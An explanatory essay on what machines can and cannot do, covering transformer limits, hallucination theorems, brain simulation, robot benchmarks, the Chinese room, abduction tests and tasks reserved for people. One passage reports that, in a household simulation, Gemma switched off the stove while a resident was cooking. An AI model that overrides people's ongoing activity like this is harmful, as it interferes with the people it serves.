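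Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the practical benefits we would get if P and NP were equal, while secret codes remain unbroken. Codes are different because their designers choose keys at random, which is meant to make nearly every case hard. A common kind of key has 256 bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would need on the order of 10⁵¹ years to try them all. People can't guess such a key, and machines will probably never find one in practice, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

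### What a transformer can do in one pass

Other theorems apply only to one design of machine. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate the attention layers described earlier with simpler layers. A transformer normally runs through its layers once to choose each word fragment. The number of layers is fixed, so it uses the same number per fragment whether the question is easy or hard.

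Transformers may be limited on tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups while someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a certain kind of shallow circuit can. If a widely believed conjecture about such circuits is true, no such transformer of fixed size can track the ball in one pass through swap sequences of every length.

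The limit is less severe than it sounds, because a network could combine the effects of neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't show how long a sequence of swaps must be before a real model fails. That also depends on whether the model learned such a method in training.

A model can avoid this limit by writing out its steps. If it writes down where the ball is after each swap, it needs only the last position and the next swap to continue. It also runs through all its layers again for each fragment it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can solve every problem in P this way if the number of written steps may grow as a power of the input's length. With unlimited steps and memory, they can imitate any computer.

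These results show that suitable settings for the network's numbers exist, but training might not find them. Real models also make mistakes along the way and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. But those are practical problems, and a model that can run programs can track the ball with a few lines of code.

### Must language models hallucinate?

Several mathematical results seem to show that language models will always hallucinate, that is, state false things as if they were facts.

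Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof in 2024 that uses much the same trick as the halting proof. They assume that a program can list all the language models we might build and number all the possible questions. They then define an imaginary "truth" in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

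So no model could be right about every question whatever the truth is. But this truth is constructed to make the models wrong, and the theorem doesn't show how often they must be wrong about real questions, such as what the capital of France is. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The same construction would work against any list of people whose answers we knew in advance.

Another 2024 result, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, is more relevant to real errors. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model with only basic training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate on average. By similar reasoning, a birdwatcher who has seen many species just once can infer that there are probably many others she hasn't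 seen at all.

However, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues wrote in 2025 that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. A program that looks up questions in a table of checked answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes anything up, though it isn't very useful. Kalai and his colleagues blame hallucination on tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Such tests are probably also one reason models rarely ask clarifying questions. Although the theorems show that no machine can answer every question correctly, they still allow for one that almost never makes a false claim.

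### Things nobody can predict

Physics limits prediction for people and machines alike. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error in the measured temperature doubles every two days. An error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree in 20 days. If we make every thermometer a thousand times more accurate, we gain only another 20 days. A better computer can't make up for this, because the measurements don't contain the missing information.

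More accurate measurement can't remove the limit entirely, since quantum theory restricts how exactly anyone can know the state of a physical system. On the standard interpretation, some events also have no earlier cause that fixes when they happen. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one hour, the best possible prediction is that it has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour.

Sometimes the information exists but the machine doesn't have it. A one-time pad is a code in which the sender shifts each letter of a message by a secret random amount and never uses the same shifts again. If someone intercepts the letters KQXM, the message could be STAY, FLEE or any other four-letter message, because some set of shifts turns each of them into KQXM and every set is equally likely. No computer, however powerful, can tell which one the sender wrote without other evidence.

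A prediction can also fail because the person it concerns hears it. Suppose a machine must tell Ann whether she will raise her hand, and Ann always does the opposite of what it says. No announcement can be right, for the same reason that H can't be right about D. A human predictor would also fail.

These limits matter less for acting than for forecasting. A cyclist can't predict every gust of wind, but she stays upright by correcting her balance after each one. A machine could likewise work well in unpredictable surroundings if it detected changes and reacted quickly enough.

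### Simulating a brain

The best argument that machines can do whatever people can do doesn't depend on language models or on any trend:

1. The brain does everything it does through physical processes.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as necessary.
3. A computer that simulated a brain accurately enough would solve the same problems as the person.
4. So a computer could do any intellectual task that a person can do.

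Ilya Sutskever makes this argument briefly when he calls the brain a biological computer, and even Hubert Dreyfus accepted that simulating a brain was possible in principle.

People who believe that thinking requires a non-physical soul reject the first premise. The second premise is often called the physical Church–Turing thesis, and it is easy to confuse with the original Church–Turing thesis. The original states that a simple kind of computer can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out with pencil and paper by following exact rules. The evidence for it is very strong, partly because the different definitions of such procedures that mathematicians proposed turned out to be equivalent. The physical version is a claim about nature, so mathematics alone can't prove it. Physicists can calculate the behaviour of many systems from known laws, which supports it, but they might still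 discover a process that no computer can simulate.

Penrose thinks the brain contains such a process. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the premise because they think human beings are too complex for any model to capture. *A third transition in science?* argues that living things keep finding new uses for the objects around them, and that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce those uses in advance. It concludes that organisms can't be universal computers and that general AI is impossible, though it says a formal proof is unlikely.

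Nobody can list every possible use of a brick in advance, but this doesn't seem enough to rule out general AI. A person who needs a doorstop can think of using a brick without having the complete list, and a program doesn't need the list either.

To do a person's job, a simulated brain only has to think as well as she does, not predict her thoughts. Chaos would probably soon make its thoughts differ from hers, but that alone wouldn't stop it from doing the job. Similarly, a weather model can keep producing realistic storms long after they stop matching the real ones.

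The third premise is plausible for tasks that we judge by their results. A simulated translator produces real translations, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The philosopher John Searle denied that a simulation would understand what it was translating, but whether it understands is a separate question from whether it could do the task.

Even if all three premises are true, simulating a brain might take too much computation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections between them. If updating each connection a thousand times a second were enough, and each update took one operation, a computer would need about 10¹⁷ operations a second, which the largest supercomputers exceed. If the simulation had to include individual molecules, it would need vastly more. In 2005, a cluster of 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second of activity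 in a simplified model with 100 billion neurons, so it ran more than four million times slower than a brain.

Researchers would also need to know how a particular brain is connected. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, so accurately simulating one is out of reach in practice for now. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't show that it will always be, because the engineer in it learns only from behaviour, and a brain scan would give her a different kind of information. Still, they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and they are right that possibility in principle may matter very little.

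But the argument doesn't depend on anyone building a copy of a brain. If a simulation would work, at least one program can do everything a person can do by thinking, and other programs may do the same with much less computation.

The argument covers only what people can already do, alone or together, since a large enough computer could simulate a whole team. It gives no reason to think that machines could solve the halting problem or forecast the weather a year ahead. At most, it supports a narrower version of step 4, that no intellectual task people can do is out of reach for machines in principle.

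## Do some tasks need a body, a mind or a human being?

A computer that could match people at every kind of thinking might still fail at tasks that require a body, a mind or a human being. Robots remain poor at most housework, but this looks like a limit of current methods. The best-known arguments about the mind are arguments against machine understanding, not against machines' ability to do the work. A few tasks are permanently out of reach for machines because, by definition, a person must do them, however capable machines become.

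### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives two examples. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could multiply them in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but software didn't match them at this kind of task until the 2010s.

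Moravec's explanation was evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but he believed abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, catching a ball feels easy because highly refined machinery in the brain handles it without our noticing. The brain has no such machinery for long multiplication, so it feels hard even though it takes very little computing.

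The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox holds generally. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose a list has 100 tasks: 25 easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. Across the whole list, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. But if researchers discuss only the last two groups, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines, so the paradox seems to hold for all tasks.

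Narayanan also warns against taking comfort from the paradox. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example until neural networks suddenly became much better at it around 2012. The same could happen with robots. His criticism is fair, but robots struggle with many things that toddlers can do, and there are more specific explanations for this than evolution.

One obstacle is a shortage of data. In *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, van der Hoeven reports the roboticist Ken Goldberg's estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. No comparable record of robot movements exists. If robots needed 100,000 years of practice, 10,000 of them working around the clock would get it in ten years. That would be slow and expensive, but the shortage wouldn't be permanent.

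Another explanation is the physics of touch. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two roboticists whether the humanoid robots they had worked on could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved.

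Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, blames poor control of force. Most current systems learn where to move a robot's hands but not how hard to press. A robot arm that tries to hold an exact position acts like a stiff spring, and the force of a spring is its stiffness multiplied by how far it is from its target:

F = k × x

Suppose a robot arm aims for a point two millimetres below the surface of a table. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. With a stiffness of 500, it presses with one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. But an arm that is soft in every direction can't place things precisely. Kuindersma explains that an arm writing on a whiteboard should be soft towards the board and stiff along it.

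Engineers have known how to do this for more than 40 years, but their methods require detailed knowledge of the robot and the task, which nobody has for every object in a stranger's kitchen. Many robots also avoid trouble by moving slowly.

The two explanations overlap, because videos and human demonstrations mostly leave out the forces involved. A million videos of people opening bottles would not show how hard any of them gripped. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Russ Tedrake of MIT wants to collect much more data and train large models on it, while Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the current design of these models is "doomed to fail".

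### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence, which makes software for controlling robots, trained the model in *π0.5* (2025) on many kinds of data, including about 400 hours of robots doing housework in about 100 homes. The company then took robots to three real homes not in the training data and told them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket.

Many of these jobs lasted two to five minutes, and the team reports consistent success over ten trials of each. The scoring gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%.

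The team also trained models on housework data from between 3 and 104 places and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more places. The model trained on all 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that much of the difficulty with new homes came from a lack of variety in the data.

A year later, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) reported in *π0.7* that the company's newer model could follow varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. After a person talked it through the steps, it could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which was also new to it. The developer ran these tests on its own product and chose the tasks.

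Tests in simulated kitchens give much lower scores. The maintainers of the RoboCasa benchmark re-tested the system in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) on 50 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded in 23.6% of attempts. It moved an object from the sink to the counter 97% of the time, but it turned off the stove only 13% of the time and never completed the tea-arranging task.

Its average was 48% on the 18 single-step tasks and only about 10% on the other 32, which combine several steps. Compounding errors could explain most of this gap, since a robot with a 48% chance of succeeding at each step would complete three steps in a row only 11% of the time. If so, raising each step to 90% would raise success on three-step tasks to 73%, and moderate progress on simple skills could look like a breakthrough on whole jobs.

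General-purpose models can also control robots. With the software in *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash controlled a simulated robot on 24 kitchen tasks without any training for that setting. It succeeded in 53 of 240 attempts (22.1%).

Many of the failures are physical. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes robots that drop a bowl just before it reaches the microwave, turn on the wrong burner, or pick up a pan but fail to tip its contents onto a plate. Others are failures of judgement. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of robots working with smart household devices, Google's Gemma model passed 11 tasks in the main test house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. In seven of the eight homes where researchers tested its handling of the stove, it switched the stove off while a resident was cooking.

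A simple script written for these tasks had completed all of them, so the simulated robot was physically able to do them. Gemma could not reliably determine when to act, which is similar to the problem of noticing that a request is unclear.

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the owner can keep the surroundings the same. Scientific American reports that Figure AI's humanoid robots work on assembly lines and that UBTECH's can lift and carry loads on production lines. This work is useful, but it doesn't show that a robot could walk into an unfamiliar workshop and start work.

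So some housework is out of reach for now, but only in practice. Human bodies obey the same physics as machines, and no known law prevents a machine from having equally good hands. Tedrake also says that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them remotely. If he is right, robots mainly lack better control, though some jobs may also need better hands and touch sensors. These are all engineering problems.

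Experts disagree only about how long it will take. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from a solution. That September, Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

### The Chinese room

Dreyfus thought that intelligence itself might need a body. John Searle had a different objection, which would apply even to a machine with a perfect body and perfect answers. In a paper of 1980, he imagined himself in a room with a set of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't know. The instructions tell him how to manipulate the characters and which ones to pass back. They are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. His argument is roughly this:

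1. A person can carry out any computer program by hand.
2. Searle could carry out a program that answers questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer running that program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Perhaps Searle, the instructions and the notes together understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand it even though no single cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand it.

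The story also makes the work sound much quicker than it would be. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word fragment. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to write that fragment. Few of us have reliable intuitions about what a process that large could understand. This is a reason to doubt step 2 as an argument about the whole system, but it isn't evidence that the system understands.

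Searle's argument assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker, so someone who accepts it can also accept that a machine could translate a contract or diagnose an illness as well as any person. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he thought that at least some machines understand. He thought that understanding depends on the brain's physical powers, and that another machine with the right powers might have it too.

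Some critics also claim that machines fail because they don't understand. Kempt and Lavie (2026) hold a moderate version of this view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They argue that reasoning models really do reason, by imitating a person who thinks aloud, tries different approaches and corrects mistakes. They don't think this requires understanding, but they expect the reasoning to be brittle because the models lack common sense and a connection to the world. Researchers can test this prediction by giving models unfamiliar problems and counting the errors. Performance tests can't settle Searle's claim, because he already assumes that the machine performs well.

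### Can machines find the best explanation?

Erik Larson, who trained as a philosopher and a programmer, argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody knew how to make a computer do abduction, which is inference to the best explanation.

Suppose someone finds a puddle on the kitchen floor. Deduction applies a rule. Overfilled sinks spill, so if the sink has overfilled, there will be water on the floor. Induction generalises from past cases, such as three earlier puddles that all came from the dishwasher. Abduction starts with the puddle and looks for the best explanation, perhaps a burst pipe, a leaking fridge or the dog. The explanation may be one the person has never met before.

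Infinitely many stories could explain the puddle, yet people somehow consider only a few sensible ones. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, an admiring review by William Dembski, says that Larson found no way to do this by computer and thought that combining deduction with induction would not be enough. Larson saw no good reason to consider human-level AI inevitable, but he did not claim it was impossible.

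Dembski also says that machines do no better than chance on Winograd schemas. That was out of date when the book appeared, since systems had come close to human accuracy in 2019. The claim about abduction needed a better test, because most benchmarks either list the possible answers or require finding only one short fact.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) tested models on a detective board game. Each case starts with a short story and a few questions, such as how a man died. The player then visits about 15 places and reads a clue at each. After every visit, the player answers all the questions again in their own words. The cases come on printed cards and are not available online, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

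Five computer science students at University College London and 22 language models worked through 11 cases with 37 questions in total. GPT-4.1 marked the answers from 0 to 3, and it agreed with human markers almost as often as they agreed with one another. The overall score is the average of the mean score across all stages of a case and the score at the end.

| Solver | Mean across the case | At the end | Overall |
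|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that models rose from the bottom quarter of such students to about the top 5% during nine months of 2025. They are 95% confident that models reached at least the top 14%. They attribute about half of the rise to the arrival of reasoning models. The low starting point applies to ordinary language models, since o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, had already beaten the average student.

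GPT-5 beat all five students, but that is a very small sample. A student picked at random would also have a one in six chance of beating five others. The estimates of the top 5% and 14% therefore depend partly on how far ahead GPT-5 was and on assumptions about how students' scores are spread.

The students may also have been able to do better. Those who took longer scored higher, and only the winner of each case got a bonus, which may have discouraged the others. GPT-5's lead was largest in the middle of the cases and fairly small at the end, when it scored 2.41 and the best student scored 2.30. Some students may have been unwilling to write down a guess before they had much evidence.

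Even so, the study is good evidence against the claim that abduction has no workable implementation. GPT-5 Thinking rated how important each kind of reasoning was to each question, and abduction averaged 3.1 out of 4, compared with 2.4 for deduction and 1.1 for induction. The questions were open-ended, so the model had to come up with its own explanations. Leelawat and Griffin describe some of GPT-5's early answers as bold leaps from several slight clues that people easily missed.

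Training on text probably helps a model with Larson's problem of infinitely many explanations much as experience helps people. The training text contains many stories in which a puddle came from a pipe and few in which it came from a burglar's bucket, so the model generates the likely explanations first. It can then write out the consequences of each and check them against the clues.

A detective game is easier than most real mysteries. Its author has planted enough clues to find the answer and written questions that identify what needs explaining. A scientist may have neither advantage. The models also did worse relative to the students as cases got longer, although even the longest had only about 4,000 words. Larson could reasonably say that finding a new explanation in an open-ended investigation remains unsolved, but that claim is narrower than his original one and concerns what machines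 have done so far.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose objection to simulating a brain appeared in the last section, think that the obstacle is permanent. They set out the argument at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline, it is:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human brain and body.
2. To give a machine the same ability, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that system well enough.
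3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. So no machine will have human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. A jet engine is complicated, but its thousands of parts keep the same functions, so engineers can describe them with equations. A brain is complex because it keeps changing its own parts and the way they affect one another, and it responds differently in every setting. Landgrebe and Smith argue that learning from data can't overcome this, because statistical methods require future cases to resemble past ones, and a living system doesn't settle into a stable pattern that anyone could sample.

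A simple game shows where this is right and where it is incomplete. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The early draws have a lasting effect, so one urn may end up 90% red and the next 20% red. Records from a thousand old urns don't help predict which colour will dominate a new one.

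But the records are enough to learn to predict an urn's next draw from its earlier draws. After *r* red draws and *b* blue ones, the chance of red is (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *b* + 2). After seven reds and one blue, for example, it is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. A learner that uses this history can predict the next draw as well as anyone could, although no two urns develop alike.

A language model likewise uses the conversation so far to choose its next words, so it doesn't need every conversation to follow the same course. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the urn has one fixed rule, while people keep changing theirs. That is true, and a model trained on old text will miss new slang and events, as people do when they return after years abroad. But it can read about them in the conversation, and its makers can train it again.

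Step 2 is the weaker premise, because a machine may do a person's job in a different way. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that chess, unlike conversation, is a closed system with fixed rules. In 2022 they concluded that machines would not master human language. Since then, GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute Turing test, and models have learned to do long tasks from ordinary instructions. Five minutes is short, and the models still rarely ask what an unclear request means. But these results are hard to explain if imitating human conversation requires a model of the brain that nobody can make.

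Their argument works better for long-range forecasts of a person or a society, but nobody has shown that people can make those either.

### Tasks that call for a person

Some tasks are out of reach for machines by definition. A robot may run the 100 metres faster than any athlete, but it can't win a race for human beings, just as a motorcycle can't. A program may correctly predict that a patient would agree to an operation, but its prediction doesn't count as the patient's consent. A machine can report what its camera recorded at the scene of a fire, but it can't give a survivor's testimony.

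In the last two cases, most people can't do the task either. The best surgeon in the world can't consent on behalf of an adult patient who is able to decide for herself, and no actor can give the survivor's testimony. Both are excluded because of who they are, not for lack of skill, so a machine's exclusion from these tasks isn't evidence that it lacks an ability either.

Work that people do for their own benefit is similar. A machine can dig a garden but can't give the gardener the enjoyment of digging it. It can write a student's essay, but the student won't learn much from that.

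Like the halting problem, these tasks are permanently out of reach for machines. But anyone could invent such a task without knowing anything about computers, by adding "and a human must do it" to any task. To make a useful claim about machines, we have to separate the result from the requirement that a person produce it. A machine can cover the 100 metres, and it may help the survivor write down her testimony.

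Laws exclude machines too, but they can change, and they differ from place to place. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents around the world on inventions that he said his program DABUS had made. Although the program had the same abilities everywhere, American and British courts ruled that an inventor must be a person, while South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor.

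It isn't always clear whether logic or only the law keeps machines from doing a task. Some would say that a jury of machines wouldn't be a jury at all, whatever the law allowed, because the accused has a right to be judged by other citizens. One test is to imagine that the law let machines serve. If a machine could then do everything a jury is for, only the law had excluded it. But if the purpose of a jury is to hear from fellow citizens, changing the law on jury service wouldn't be enough unless machines also became citizens.

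### What people prefer

Customers may also want a human being when neither logic nor law requires one. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still watch and pay for matches between humans.

Experiments confirm that people value the same work less when they think a machine made it. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, randomly labelling each as human-made or AI-made. People rated the pictures labelled human-made higher for beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, differences between the pictures can't explain the result.

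Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers were slightly worse than chance at telling AI-written poems from those of well-known poets. The readers tended to rate the AI poems higher, but gave a poem lower ratings when told that a machine wrote it. So they preferred human authorship itself, which they could not detect in the poems. Sellers could exploit this preference by hiding how they made something, and it will protect human poets only if readers can trust the label that says who wrote a poem.

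Sympathy seems to work the same way. In nine studies published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave more than 6,000 people sympathetic replies written by AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

Searle's question matters here because someone who is grieving may want to hear from a person who has felt grief, and the right words alone can't provide that. If machines never have feelings, they will never be able to meet this wish honestly. Whether they could have feelings is an open question, and even if they could, the grieving person might still want to hear from a human being.

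Some work may stay human because people want a human to do it, but perhaps not very much. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider a future in which machines can replace human labour ever more cheaply. They don't count on the work that stays human to support everyone, and they argue that if wages fell a lot, societies would need to distribute income in other ways, such as benefits or widely shared ownership of capital. People could still work for structure, purpose and company.

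Price will affect how long a preference for human workers keeps people in work. Suppose a human barber charges $30 and a robot of equal skill charges $20. Customers who value the human company at more than $10 will choose the barber. If the robot's price falls to $2, only those who value it at more than $28 will, so many customers will leave even though their tastes haven't changed. Rising incomes could have the opposite effect, because richer people can pay more for company.

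Tastes may change too. People who grow up with machines may care less about who wrote a poem, or human work may become more desirable as it becomes rarer. The experiments measure what people thought in the first few years of capable AI, so they are weak evidence about whether any preference will last.

### What computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that what computers should do was a more important question than what they can do. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it so readily, and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients.

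In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that we should not give computers some tasks, such as judging people in court, even if they can do them. He recalled John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer and answering "nothing." Weizenbaum thought that even a computer that knew everything a judge knows should not judge people.

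One of his reasons was that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. This is partly a claim about ability, and that part may turn out to be false, since a machine could come to make decisions that people consider wise and merciful. His other reason doesn't depend on how good the machine's decisions are. He thought that such decisions belong to people, who share the life of the person they judge and can take responsibility.

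Refusing to use a machine also does harm if the machine is better. Suppose a hospital's doctors wrongly send home 50 of every 1,000 emergency patients and a program would wrongly send home 30. Insisting on a human decision then means wrongly sending home 20 more patients per 1,000. Anyone who still thinks a person should decide has to justify those extra mistakes to the patients they harm. Insisting on a human is easier to justify for a prison sentence than for reading an X-ray, because the accused can demand reasons from someone who will answer for the decision.

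A ban of this kind could last forever, but only if people kept choosing it. Banning machines from a task also makes sense only if they can do it or might soon be able to.
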